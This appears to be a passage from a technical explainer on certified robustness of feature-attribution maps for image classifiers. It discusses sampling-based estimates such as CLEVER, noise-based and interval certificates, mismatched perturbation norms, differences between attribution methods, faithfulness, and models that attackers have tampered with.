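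CLEVER is meant only for functions with a limited slope, so Goodfellow replaced the vertical jumps in a staircase function with very steep ramps. If the ramps take up a millionth of the range of one input, 1,000 random samples have only about a 0.1% chance of hitting one. The score doesn't indicate when the samples have missed every ramp.

Levine and colleagues also use random samples, but to estimate an average. One extreme value can change the average of bounded scores only slightly, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the error for any model. Sampling gives no similar guarantee for a maximum, because the steepest point may lie in a region too small for any sample to reach.

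### What a certificate leaves open

Each certificate covers only one measure of perturbation size. The noise-based guarantees limit the perturbation's L2 length, whereas most attacks in the earlier tests limited the change to each colour value. On ImageNet, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 12, roughly 120 times Anani and colleagues' radius of 0.10. A perturbation of length 0.10 spread evenly over the image would change each value by less than a tenth of one colour level. The interval method limits each value separately, which matches the usual budget better.

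The guarantee also covers only one attribution method, and often only that method's averaged map. A certificate for the averaged map does not cover the ordinary gradient map of the same model. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that no attribution method can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable requirements, which makes some disagreement between methods unavoidable.

A certificate for an attribution map does not guarantee that the prediction stays the same. The noise-based certificates hold whether or not the predicted class changes, so they cover both prediction-preserving and dual attacks within the radius. Like any guarantee that covers changes of class, they also help an explanation-preserving attacker, who wants to change the prediction without changing the map.

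A certificate also does not test faithfulness. For a model that highlights the same pixel in every image, the noise-based formula gives an infinite radius, because that pixel's averaged score is 1 and the others are 0. Some formal methods instead certify what an explanation contains, for example by proving that a chosen set of features is enough to fix the prediction while the other features vary within limits. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* gives a related but weaker guarantee, the probability that a prediction stays the same when more features are revealed. The method works with any model, whereas earlier certificates of this kind relied on heavily smoothed classifiers and were often conservative.

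Most certificates assume that nobody has changed the model. An attacker could retrain it so that its attribution maps highlight the border of every image, and still obtain a valid certificate for those misleading maps. Wicker and colleagues' intervals partly address this because they can also bound how much a gradient map changes when every weight changes by up to a fixed percentage. The bound is computed from the weights the certifier has, so it helps only if nobody had already tampered with them, and it does not cover retraining that changes them by more than that percentage.
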